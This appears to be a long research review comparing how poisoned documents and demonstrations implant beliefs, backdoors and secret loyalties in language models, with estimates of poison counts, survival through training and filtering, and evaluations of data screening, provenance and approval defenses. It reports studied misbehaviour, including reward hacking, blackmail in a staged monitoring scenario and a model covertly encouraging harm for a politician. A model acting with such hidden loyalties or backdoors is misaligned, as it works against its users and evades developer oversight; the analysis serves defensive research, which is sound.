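Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether an implanted belief would shape what a model learned next. Models that learn to reward hack can become misaligned more broadly, for example by deceiving users or resisting oversight. Inoculation prompting can prevent this broader misalignment by presenting the hacking as acceptable during training. Jose and Stastny wanted to achieve the same effect by training the model on documents beforehand.

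Researchers generated about 56,000 documents, totaling some 200 million tokens, in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these documents and an equal number of ordinary ones, then used reinforcement learning to train it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. Correct solutions failed these tests, so the model had to cheat to score well.

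The documents seemed to work. The researchers ran eleven tests, most adapted from Slocum and colleagues, and found that the trained model expressed the new view more than the original model did, even in debates and when told to question its beliefs. It also judged examples of its own cheating more favorably.

Yet the model trained on the documents became more misaligned after learning to cheat than a model that had never trained on them. The researchers measured misalignment as an average of eight ratings from automated audits and the results of two staged scenarios. Runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, and runs without them scored 0.25 to 0.36. An inoculation prompt, by contrast, kept the original model about as misaligned as models that had never learned to cheat.

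Training on the documents changed the model before any reinforcement learning. In one of the staged scenarios, the model learns that a company will soon install a system to monitor it, and the model has information it could use for blackmail. After training on the documents, the share of misaligned responses in this scenario rose from almost zero to about 90%. Jose and Stastny aren't sure why, and they mention that critics have called the scenario unrealistic. The next table excludes this scenario.

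| Model | Score before reinforcement learning | Score after learning to cheat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Llama trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

On this measure, the documents made almost no difference at first, but learning to cheat then raised misalignment four times as much. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's association between reward hacking and misalignment, and that this outweighed any effect of the favorable message.

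They argue that the documents failed because they had to override an association the model already had. To test this, they trained another copy on about 19,000 documents in which models that reward hack also favor consequentialist answers to ethical questions, which judge actions by their results. The original model did not strongly associate reward hacking with consequentialist answers. After the same reinforcement learning, this copy gave many more consequentialist answers. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had much effect alone.

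The distinction between new and existing associations fits both experiments, but Jose and Stastny call it a simplification. They tested one model in one training environment, and the concept of reward hacking may be unusually hard to separate from misalignment. A larger or better-designed set of documents might have worked. They also cite a study by OpenAI researchers in which the benefits of training on documents about aligned AI often disappeared after further training or in more realistic tests.

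*Shallow Beliefs* is therefore a problem for one version of the belief explanation, because tests of what a model says and defends can't reliably predict how it will generalize from later training. But the paper doesn't imply that the declarative documents in the agent backdoor should have failed, since they taught a new link between a trigger and a command. The consequentialism experiment even resembles the backdoor result, because the documents' effect was hard to see at first and appeared after later training had taught the model something else.

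Documents might easily teach Orrin that it prefers Brindle & Rowe, because this would be a new association. But they might do little to make Orrin act on the preference when the user would be worse off, because a great deal of earlier training supports the idea that assistants should serve their users.

### Documents for the facts, demonstrations for the habit

Marks and colleagues combined documents and demonstrations in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025. They first trained a model on documents about supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score responses during preference training. According to these documents, reward models favor odd features, such as chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the errors. The model also exploited others that were described only in the documents.

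The documents supplied facts about which responses would score well, and the later training taught the model to act on facts of that kind. Demonstrations of a few errors would not have taught it the others. Knowledge from documents can therefore extend a behavior well beyond the demonstrated cases, and an audit of the demonstrations would miss this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams who investigated the model still found its hidden objective.

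Together, these results suggest that documents teach content a model can state and apply across many settings, including content about itself. Demonstrations teach it to respond in a certain way and leave it to infer the reason. Documents can change behavior without any demonstrations, as the false oven temperature did, when the model's existing aims give it a reason to use the information. They seem less reliable when the behavior also requires new aims or has to compete with older training. This account seems to fit better than a simple contrast between beliefs and habits, but it is an interpretation of a few experiments with different goals, most of them on the same Llama model.

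### How many documents it takes

The corpora in these experiments are much larger than the 250 documents that made models write gibberish.

| Work | Content | Size of the corpus | Did the researchers try smaller corpora? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | One false claim | 40,000 documents | Yes, down to 500 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | One hidden behavior | 40,000 documents | No |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | One hidden behavior | 3,000 demonstrations | No |
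| Jose and Stastny | A favorable view of reward hacking | About 56,000 documents | Only to measure misalignment before reinforcement learning |
| Jose and Stastny | A link between reward hacking and consequentialism | About 19,000 documents | No |

The researchers chose these sizes, and most had no reason to look for a minimum. Slocum and colleagues report that 40,000 documents cost about $80 to generate, so a team that wants a reliable effect can afford to make plenty.

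The best evidence on how many documents it takes to implant a belief comes from an experiment with corpora of 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Models usually began to adopt the false claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. At 10,000, they expressed the more plausible claims at high rates when asked directly. For egregious claims and on harder tests, adoption continued to increase with more documents.

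Implanting the belief took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, which is 8 to 40 times as many as the 250 gibberish documents but only about 2 to 12 times as much text (1 to 5 million tokens, compared with 420,000). Neither ratio is strong evidence about documents as such, because the experiments also differ in the stage of training, the model and the measure of success.

The number of unique documents also matters less than the totals suggest. Slocum and colleagues reduced the number of unique documents while keeping the amount of training fixed, so the model saw each one more often. For the more plausible claims, a much smaller set worked about as well. But for one egregious claim, cutting the set from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the model's rate of expressing it from 80% to 50%. A count of unique documents can therefore understate how many times a model has trained on a claim.

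The variety of the texts had an effect separate from their number. When the researchers kept the number at 40,000 but made the texts more alike, the models still gave the false answer to direct questions but were much less likely to use it in indirect reasoning. Testing only whether a model can repeat a claim would miss this difference, and would probably underestimate how many texts are needed to change the model's behavior.

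To test whether misalignment rose before reinforcement learning because the mixture had too little ordinary text, Jose and Stastny reduced the synthetic documents from half of the mixture to 10% and then 1%, leaving about 11,300 and 1,500 documents. Misalignment rose slightly rather than falling, and most of the rise again came from the blackmail scenario. Because the documents were long, 1,500 of them still contained roughly 5 million tokens, the top of the range in which Slocum and colleagues saw beliefs emerge. Jose and Stastny didn't report whether the smaller corpora implanted the belief or changed the outcome of later training.

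*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents per fact for ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning. It also trained models to believe whatever facts their prompt contained, using 200 to 500 documents for each training fact. Beliefs produced this way gave way more easily when someone argued against them. The lower figure isn't the number of documents needed to implant a fact, because the prompt already contains the fact when the model uses it.

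The 3,000 demonstrations in the hidden-behavior experiment aren't a known minimum either. Simple triggers have needed 50 to 90 demonstrations in fine-tuning, and a hidden command in an agent has needed about 1,000, but nobody reduced the 3,000 to see when flattery or a political preference would stop appearing. We therefore can't conclude from 40,000 documents and 3,000 demonstrations that one demonstration has the same effect as 13 documents.

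It is also unknown whether the number of declarative documents needed to implant a behavior would stay nearly constant as the ordinary data grows. In most of these experiments, synthetic documents made up half of the training mixture, a far higher share than an attacker could expect in pretraining. Jose and Stastny reduced that share to 1%, but they also reduced the number of documents, so their runs can't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number.

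## Does a secret loyalty need more examples than a simple trigger?

A secret loyalty probably needs more examples than a simple trigger, but nobody has measured how many more. In the closest attempt, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), Lamerton and Roger trained a loyalty into a model with a file of about 60,000 conversations, and a simple backdoor into the same model with fewer than 1,000 examples. They attribute the gap to the complexity of the loyal behavior. But they report no attempt to plant the loyalty with less data, and other research has found that a few hundred examples can sometimes change a model's behavior broadly.

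### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open assistant model from Alibaba. They tried to make each model secretly loyal to a real politician. If a user held extreme views and seemed ready to act on them in ways that would help this politician, the model was supposed to encourage the user, even toward serious harm. It was supposed to behave like an ordinary assistant with everyone else, including equally extreme supporters of other people.

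This is still a narrow loyalty, because the researchers chose the kind of response in advance and the model never has to work out how to serve the politician. The condition is looser than a fixed string, though, since the model has to infer what the user wants and who would benefit.

The training data consisted of 60,237 synthetic conversations demonstrating how the assistant should behave. In about 65% of them (roughly 39,000), the assistant showed the loyal behavior. In the rest it refused, either because the condition was absent or because the user supported a different politician. These examples, called negatives, taught the model when not to act. The researchers also trained a second 7B model on only the loyal conversations.

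The models were tested on new conversations, with new types of users and writing styles, written by a different language model from the ones that produced the training data. Another model judged whether any response in a conversation showed the loyalty. In the table, the activation rate is how often the loyalty appeared in conversations with both the right condition and the right politician. The other two columns measure selectivity, the share of conversations in which the model correctly did not show the loyalty.

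| Model | Activation rate | Held back when the condition was absent | Held back for other politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7B | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32B | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7B, no negatives | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |

Activation rates did not visibly differ across the three model sizes. But each rate has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points, and all three sizes were trained on the same data, so the 32B model might have needed fewer examples to reach a similar rate.

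The 7B model trained without negatives activated slightly more often when it should have, and much more often when it shouldn't have. It encouraged 39% of extreme users who were hostile to the politician, but only 5% of users who weren't extreme. It seems to have learned to respond to extremism about this politician, whichever side the user was on. It also activated in 19% of conversations about other politicians, mostly those with similar politics. It did so in 9 of 17 conversations about one politician and 0 of 11 about another. Lamerton and Roger think 13% is a more plausible overall rate than 19%, because a hand check found that the judge sometimes flagged loyalty where there was none.

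So the loyal examples were enough to teach the behavior, but the model learned whom to be loyal to from the negatives. Similarly, conversations in which Orrin recommends Brindle & Rowe might teach it to favor any similar tea company, unless other conversations show it treating the company's rivals normally.

The selectivity figures also depend on the test. In an earlier write-up of the project, Lamerton and Roger used held-out conversations from the same source as the training data. The three main models activated in 85 to 93% of conversations where the condition was present, but stayed inactive in only 73 to 85% of those where it was absent. The model without negatives stayed inactive in just 26%. If these are the same models as in the table, they activated less often on unfamiliar conversations, whether or not the condition was present. Some of the near-perfect selectivity in the table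 may therefore come from a general tendency not to activate on unfamiliar conversations.

### Activation in improvised conversations

A loyalty is only useful to its principal if it carries over to situations that nobody wrote examples for. Lamerton and Roger tested this with Petri, an automated auditing agent from Anthropic that improvises the user's side of a conversation. Even when they told Petri both the politician and the condition, the 1.5B, 7B and 32B models showed the loyal behavior in only 8, 10 and 8 out of 20 conversations, respectively.

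Even these figures may overstate the loyalty. Before any loyalty training, the 1.5B model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. A weak assistant will often go along with an insistent user, whichever politician the user supports. Lamerton and Roger conclude that their training produced an especially narrow behavior, and that an attacker with more resources and better data could broaden it.

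This makes it hard to say even that 60,000 examples worked. They were enough for conversations fairly similar to the training data, but not for a loyalty that holds up reliably elsewhere. More examples might help, or the same number with more variety. Variety mattered a lot when Slocum and colleagues implanted beliefs with documents.

### The comparison with a fixed trigger

Lamerton and Roger trained the simple backdoor into the same 7B model with the same fine-tuning method. The trigger was an odd but harmless sentence, and the response was a fixed declaration of love for the politician. Activation rose sharply between 640 and 832 training examples and reached 100% by 896. They write that the secret loyalty "requires the full" file of about 60,000 conversations, and they attribute the gap to the complexity of the behavior.

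The first problem is that the two numbers measure different things. The 896 is a point on a learning curve, while the 60,000 is the size of a whole dataset. Lamerton and Roger report no learning curve for the loyalty and no smaller dataset, so the model could have reached 70% after 5,000 conversations and gained nothing from the other 55,000. We can conclude only that 60,000 were enough for that test.

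The simple backdoor also took longer to become selective. After about 1,000 examples, the model declared its love in response to 21% of inputs without the trigger. This misfire rate fell to 1% by 16,000 examples. If success means activating on the trigger and almost nowhere else, as the loyalty appears to do in the table, the backdoor may have needed about 16,000 examples, and the ratio falls from 67 to about 4. Neither ratio is a good estimate of the real difference, which depends heavily on how success is defined.

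The two behaviors also differ in harmfulness. The loyalty makes the model encourage harm, which its developers had trained it to refuse, while the simple backdoor only makes it produce a harmless sentence. Some of the extra data might have been needed to overcome that training, and a harmless loyalty, such as one to a tea company, wouldn't require it. To separate the effect of harmfulness from that of complexity, someone could train a fixed trigger with a harmful response and a flexible loyalty with a harmless one.

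The negatives made up about a third of the file and apparently weren't needed for activation, since the model trained without them activated most often. Sheshadri and colleagues used only 3,000 demonstrations of the behavior when they taught a larger model to favor Russia's interests. Although they used a different standard for success, their result is another reason not to treat 60,000 as a minimum.

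I still expect a more complex behavior to need more examples. The hidden command that Pallakonda and colleagues planted in an agent needed far more than a switch to German, even though it was only a fixed response to a date. But we don't know how many more a secret loyalty would need. To measure this, researchers could train copies of the same model on, say, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 loyal conversations, then test each copy on familiar and improvised conversations.

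### Diluting the poison

Lamerton and Roger also trained three 7B models on loyalty data mixed into ordinary conversations, at poison rates of 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125%. They kept exposures to poisoned conversations at about 48,000 in each run, counting repeats, and lowered the rate by adding ordinary data, which brought total exposures to about 384,000, 768,000 and 1.5 million.

| Poison rate | Activation rate | Held back when the condition was absent | Held back for other politicians | Activated with Petri, fully informed |
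|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 100% | 100% | 0 of 20 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 3 of 20 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 100% | 100% | 0 of 20 |

The poisoning rate fell by a factor of four, but activation barely changed. Activation was lowest in the most diluted run, but the differences are within sampling error. This fits the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data.

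This is a fairly weak test of that view, however. The lowest poison rate, 3.125%, is about 20,000 times the share that 250 documents made up of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model. The ordinary conversations also rarely contradicted the poison, since few real users are extremists asking for help on a politician's behalf. Because every run had about 48,000 exposures to the poison, the results can't show at what number the loyalty would start to fail. If 5,000 would have been enough, all three runs were far above the threshold, and a modest effect of dilution could have gone unnoticed.

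The Petri results give less support to the view that only the number of poisoned examples matters. The undiluted 7B model activated in 10 of 20 improvised conversations, and the three diluted models activated in 3 of 60 combined. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The ordinary data may have confined the loyalty to conversations resembling the poisoned examples, or it may have made the models less likely to go along with extreme users in general. In either case, keeping the count constant preserved the behavior on the written test but not in improvised conversations, which are closer to what a principal would care about.

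### What the model already knows

Some researchers expect a loyalty to need much more data because it involves more than one link between a pattern and a response. The model has to understand the principal's interests and serve them in situations that none of the examples covered. The examples will also fit narrower rules, such as a liking for breakfast tea, and ruling those out takes more examples or more varied ones.

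Critics reply that a capable model has most of this knowledge before any poisoning. When prompted to act as if it is secretly loyal to a certain government, it can play the part without extra training. Its training data already covers the government's aims and describes many advertisers, propagandists and disloyal employees who hid their motives. On this view, the poison only has to connect a cue to behavior the model can already produce, which might take few examples.

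The reply is convincing about knowledge, at least for a famous principal. A model knows nothing about Brindle & Rowe, so an attacker would have to teach it what the company sells and what would benefit the company. But a prompt is a poor guide to the amount of training required, because a prompted model has its instructions available throughout the conversation. Training has to create a lasting disposition that appears without such instructions and competes with everything the model has learned about serving its users. Those who expect a loyalty to need more data mostly accept the point about knowledge and base their argument on the need to create this disposition.

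The answer may also depend on the model. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on an attacker's behalf, but that this could change soon. If a model lacks these abilities, adding more examples would not give it a sophisticated loyalty.

### Broad changes from narrow data

The critics' best evidence comes from experiments in which a model learned far more than its examples showed. In the best-known case, *Emergent Misalignment* (*Nature*, January 2026), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect didn't appear when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class. The model had apparently generalized from the intention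 behind the code as well as from the code itself.

Later experiments have used similar amounts of data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used 4,100 training examples per dataset, and *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used between 1,089 and 1,247 harmful examples of medical, financial or sports advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compiled 41 datasets reported to have this effect, required at least 4,000 examples for its own tests to reduce the chance that a weak result came from too little data. Researchers chose these sizes, so they don't show the minimum needed.

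But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and it was more severe in larger models. Smaller models can also show it when the data is more blatant, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiment with reckless financial advice. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the models also mastered the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, and stopping the training early usually avoided the misalignment. This supports the other side of the dispute, because the broad change took more training than the narrow behavior even with the same examples.

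*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. The researchers used the model's internal activations before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would bring out misaligned answers. So what spreads seems to depend on how the model already organizes what it knows, which an attacker can't easily choose.

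### Personas and inductive backdoors

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues produced broad changes with much less data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete names from an 1838 book. The model then behaved as if it were in the 19th century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. In another experiment, they used 90 harmless biographical details that matched Adolf Hitler, none of which identified him by itself, and the model took on his persona. When they added 3,000 ordinary examples and a trigger, the persona appeared only with the trigger, according to Clarke and colleagues.

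They also introduced what they call inductive backdoors, in which the model infers both the trigger and the behavior without seeing either in training. For example, they trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the later films. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. No training example showed the bad behavior. A count of malicious examples is less meaningful for such a backdoor, because the model infers the behavior from harmless examples and what it already knows.

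Clarke and colleagues repeated the bird experiment with two small open models, and their results are more informative about how many examples are needed. They put the name Michael in each request for an old bird name and used modern bird names as the clean data. With 600 poisoned examples and no clean ones, at most 10% of answers to Michael showed the 19th-century persona. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9% in Qwen3-8B and 77.3% in Gemma-3-4b, while other users rarely saw the persona. With only 100 poisoned examples in a training set of the same total size, the figure for Gemma was 7.7%. For that model and mixture, the threshold was therefore between 100 and 600 poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues found their judge lenient, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

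These results weaken the claim that a broad disposition must take tens of thousands of examples, but they may not extend to a secret loyalty. The 19th century and Hitler are familiar to the model, so a few details are enough to point to them. Nothing comparable exists for Brindle & Rowe. The experiments also tested how a model answers general questions, and a model that talks like a Victorian is easy to notice. They did not test whether it would pursue a goal through a long task or hide what it was doing.

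A precise behavior may take more examples to implant than a broad one. The model trained to be loyal to a politician without negative examples became loyal to similar politicians as well, and the simple backdoor still activated at the wrong times long after it had started to work. Hundreds or a few thousand examples might be enough for an attacker who only wants a model to lean in some general direction. An attacker who wants it to serve a single principal, only when the situation is right and without being noticed, probably needs more, though perhaps mostly contrasting examples.

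### Later loyalty experiments

A few later projects have built on this work, but none has measured how the result depends on the amount of data. *Constitutional AI Widens Narrow Secret Loyalty of LLMs*, a LessWrong post, describes further training of Lamerton and Roger's 1.5B model, meant to make its loyal responses more varied. During this training, another model critiqued and scored its answers against written principles.

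The post sorts the responses into five categories and measures their variety by entropy, which is zero when every response falls into the same category. Entropy rose from 0.54 to 0.68 after supervised training and to 0.81 after reinforcement learning. The final model also attacked the reputation of the politician's opponents, which the original never did. So an attacker who controls a later training stage might be able to broaden a loyalty without collecting more demonstrations at the start.

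The broadening affected only what the model said to the same kind of extreme user. The evidence comes from one small model and one principal, and a language model judged nearly all of it. The post also gives another reason to be careful with selectivity figures. On the post's own test conversations, the original 1.5B model held back for other politicians only 74% of the time, compared with the 99% that Lamerton and Roger reported. The rate rose to 92% after further training, but that training included new negatives, which may explain the improvement.

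Two other releases consist of small models for testing detection methods. Shamsi's *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms* contains models that covertly favor one soft-drink brand over its rival, which is about the closest anyone has come to the example of Orrin and its tea. Some of them activate whenever a relevant topic comes up, and some vary their responses to fit the situation. *Secret Loyalty Organisms* contains ten narrow loyalties in a 1.5B model, covering five categories of principal. Both releases suggest that narrow or low-stakes loyalties aren't hard to build in small models. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, it is an open question whether current methods can produce broader loyalties, where the model judges for itself when or how to act.

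No published experiment appears to have planted a loyalty to a principal through declarative documents and then varied their number. Sheshadri and colleagues came closest when they trained a version of the Russia-favoring model on 40,000 documents, but they didn't try fewer. Documents could plausibly help where demonstrations are weakest, by telling the model who an obscure principal is and what that principal wants. No one has tested whether the model would then act on that information against its users' interests.

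## Would an insider choose documents or demonstrations, and what would catch either?

An insider who can edit post-training data would probably choose demonstrations. Fewer than 100 demonstrations have been enough to implant simple backdoors in fine-tuning, and a behavior added late goes through less further training that could remove it. Documents suit someone who can edit only the pretraining data, or who needs to teach the model facts that are hard to convey in conversations, such as who an obscure principal is and what would benefit it. This is a judgment, because no experiment has compared the two options for the same attacker.

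For a developer, this is fairly good news. Post-training sets are small enough to check closely, while nobody can read a whole pretraining corpus.

### The routes compared

Declarative documents can enter during pretraining or during a later round of training on text, so they have two columns in the table.

| | Documents in pretraining | Documents in later training | Demonstrations in post-training |
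|---|---|---|---|
| Stage touched | The web-scale corpus, before all other training | Further training on text after pretraining | Mainly supervised fine-tuning |
| Evidence on count | For a fixed command in an agent, about 500,000 worked well, 2,500 had a tiny effect and 250 had none | 2,000 to 10,000 for a false claim; 40,000 for a hidden behavior, with no smaller number tried | 50 to 90 for a simple trigger; about 1,000 for an agent's hidden command; 3,000 to 39,000 for loyalty-like behavior, with no smaller number tried |
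| Persistence | The command survived clean post-training | Claims mostly survived argument; the effects of further training were hard to predict | Less later training to survive, but clean training removed some backdoors |
| Breadth of behavior | One command, carried over to new file paths | Facts used in many kinds of task; new aims look harder to teach | A narrow loyalty that often failed to appear in improvised conversations |
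| Visibility to reviewers | A few ordinary-looking pages among billions | A large batch of text on one subject, which someone may question | Each example shows the behavior, in a set small enough to check |
| Untested | Any loyalty; most counts between 250 and 500,000 | How a loyalty depends on the number of documents | The minimum for a loyalty; survival in a full commercial pipeline |

Documents did far better than demonstrations in the October 2026 agent experiment, but Hu and colleagues modeled an outsider who can only add text to the pretraining corpus. The demonstrations therefore had to survive all of post-training and couldn't use the agent's own chat format. An insider who works on post-training faces neither restriction. These restrictions may largely explain the documents' advantage, so it could shrink or reverse for an insider.

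A fair test of the insider's choice would put poisoned documents and demonstrations into the same fine-tuning set, match them by number of tokens, and write the demonstrations in the agent's own format. Documents might still affect behavior in a wider range of situations.

Many developers now have a midtraining stage between pretraining and post-training, in which they give extra weight to high-quality text. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown whether poison persists differently there. An insider could use midtraining to plant poisoned documents late in training, so developers have reason to guard midtraining data as carefully as training conversations.

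An insider could also use both documents and demonstrations, as Marks and colleagues did in their experiment on hidden objectives. Reviewers who see only one of the two datasets may not realize how the datasets fit together.

Developers who build on public models or datasets also let outsiders influence post-training, so an attacker may not need to be an insider. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead to malicious code running on a user's machine.

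### What outsiders can already do

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on an ordinary website would end up in a model's training data. They searched 181,857 crawled pages and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced the comments in copies of these pages with poison and ran the copies through the steps that developers use to prepare web text. The poison survived text extraction in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. Multiplying these gives the share of crawled pages through which a comment could reach the training data:

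$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013 = 0.13\%.$$

That is small, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open dataset whose filters the team used. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

The comparison with 250 documents understates how many comments an attacker would need, though. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, far less than the gibberish documents. To match the 420,000 tokens in that experiment, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the corpus, which would mean trying to post on more than six million pages. The estimate also comes from one open set of filters, Dolma's, and commercial filters could be weaker as easily as stronger. Some sites may also block automated posts in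 ways that a saved copy of a page doesn't reveal.

Graf and colleagues then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing such comments, which favored one of two rivals, such as Citroen over Renault. They tested whether a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence when that sentence praised the favored rival. At a poison rate of 0.1%, poisoning raised this preference by 19 to 21 percentage points in base models of every size. After clean supervised fine-tuning, 7.4 points of this increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

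This is the most relevant result about outsiders for Brindle & Rowe, and it is mildly reassuring. It conflicts with the agent experiment, where larger models retained more of the attack, and with Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that similar preferences lasted through post-training. The difference from the agent experiment may come from the lack of a trigger, but the experiments also differ in model size, the form of the poison, and the measure of success.

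Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the poison meant to make a model output gibberish or repeat prompts, but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change its beliefs. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning, so rewriting can't be expected to protect a model from declarative documents.

### How much would reviewers have to read?

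Suppose reviewers read a random fraction $f$ of a dataset and recognize every poisoned item they see. If there are $k$ poisoned items, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

The table applies this to 250 poisoned items in two datasets, with a hundred times as much reading for the pretraining corpus.

| | Pretraining corpus | Post-training set |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the dataset | 1 billion | 100,000 |
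| Items that reviewers read | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Poisoned items expected in the sample | 0.025 | 2.5 |
| Chance of finding at least one | 2.5% | 92% |

To have a 95% chance of reading at least one poisoned item, reviewers would have to read about 1.2% of either dataset. That is 1,200 conversations, which a small team could manage, or 12 million web documents. The required share depends only on the number of poisoned items, so if that number stays nearly constant as corpora grow, reviewers have to read proportionally more.

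The 92% estimate is optimistic for two reasons. A simple trigger may take only 50 demonstrations, and 1,000 reviews would find at least one of those about 40% of the time. Reviewers may also miss a poisoned conversation when they read it. An answer that recommends a Brindle & Rowe breakfast blend is reasonable by itself, and the problem appears only when someone notices how often the company comes up. If reviewers recognized one in ten of the poisoned conversations they read, their chance of finding any of the 250 would fall from 92% to 22%. Counting how often each company or person appears across the whole set could help, since it doesn't depend on any single conversation looking wrong.

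An automated filter can scan everything, but when poison is rare, most of its warnings can be false. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean text would flag a million clean documents in a corpus of one billion. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned ones, only about one flagged document in 4,000 would be poisoned, and reading all the flagged documents at a minute each would take more than 16,000 hours. In the post-training set, the same filter would flag about 100 clean conversations, so if it caught all 250 poisoned ones, most of its warnings would be correct.

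However, a developer could delete all million flagged documents without reading them and lose only 0.1% of its corpus. That is a small loss unless the filter keeps flagging the same valuable kind of text. The main concern is then how much poison the filter misses.

Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical model with five trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens. They assume that about 287,000 poisoned tokens are enough for a backdoor, and that a filter removes 99.9% of the poison. The attacker would then need 287 million poisoned tokens before filtering, or 0.00029% of the corpus. They conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters could let enough poison through.

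The percentage makes the filter look weaker than it is. The filter forces the attacker to supply 250,000 documents instead of 250. At the 0.13% inclusion rate, an outsider relying on comments would have to try about 190 million pages, and an insider would have to explain a much larger addition to the data. The calculation also assumes that the near-constant count holds for a model almost 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained. But a filter's mistakes are unlikely to be random. If it misses one document, it may miss many similar ones, and an average accuracy of 99.9% would then offer much less protection.

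### Screening with a language model

Lamerton and Roger tested screening on the same data they used to train the loyalty to a politician. They drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture of poisoned and ordinary ones, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5. They then counted how many of the conversations with the top rating were poisoned.

| Poison rate | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
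|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6.3 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3.1 | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger call the screening reliable and a primary line of defense. They add that even at the lowest rate, a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation.

These numbers are too small to support much confidence. One correct flag out of three is compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 6% to 79%. In each mixture, the model gave the top rating to two clean conversations, about 2% of the clean ones, so if one flag were enough to start an investigation, an unpoisoned dataset would probably start one too. Across the three samples, the model gave the top rating to nine of an expected 22 poisoned conversations.

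With a 2% false-positive rate and 40% detection, the model would flag about 2,000 clean conversations and 100 poisoned ones in the post-training set of 100,000 described above, and reviewers could read them all. In the pretraining corpus described above, it would also flag 100 poisoned documents, but with about 20 million clean ones, or 200,000 clean documents for each poisoned one.

Even the lowest poison rate in this test is far higher than the rate in the gibberish experiment. The poisoned conversations were also unusually easy to spot because they showed an assistant encouraging political violence and other serious harm. The test therefore gives some support for screening post-training data for harmful behavior, but it provides little evidence about pretraining corpora or about a loyalty that appears as a slight preference for one brand of tea.

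*GradSentry* (2026) proposes screening fine-tuning data by its effect on the model instead of its content. Before training, the method calculates each example's gradient, which is the change to the weights that training on the example would call for. It uses only the gradients for the model's output layer, so the check doesn't depend on which fine-tuning method the developer plans to use. Clean examples mostly strengthen patterns the model already has, so their gradients concentrate in a few main directions. Gradients from backdoor examples should spread across more directions, and the method measures this spread as spectral entropy.

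This could catch examples that look harmless to a reader. But it relies on poisoned examples being unusual for the model, and an ordinary-looking tea recommendation may not be. The developer must also run the model on every example, which is feasible for a fine-tuning set but takes a lot of compute for a web corpus.

No content screen will catch every poisoned example, because a model can pick up another model's behavior from data that seems unrelated to that behavior, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* explains.

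### Records and approvals

Because content checks are imperfect, developers also need to know where their data came from and who changed it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, a log of every filter and transformation, and approval from more than one person for any change to a dataset. The records should include the source address and time of collection for web text, and the model that generated any synthetic text.

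A developer can use a hash to detect changes made to training data after approval. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. Suppose an engineer adds 300 conversations about Brindle & Rowe to Orrin's fine-tuning set after the company has approved it. The hash will no longer match the approved version's, and training can stop until someone explains why. If the engineer added the conversations before approval, the hash will still match, because it can't show whether the data was clean when the company approved it.

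The approval step therefore has to include some reading. A second person can look through 300 new conversations and ask why so many mention the same company. They can't do this for a new web crawl and can only check that it came from the expected crawler and went through the expected filters. That check still helps against an insider, because pretraining documents with no crawl record would stand out.

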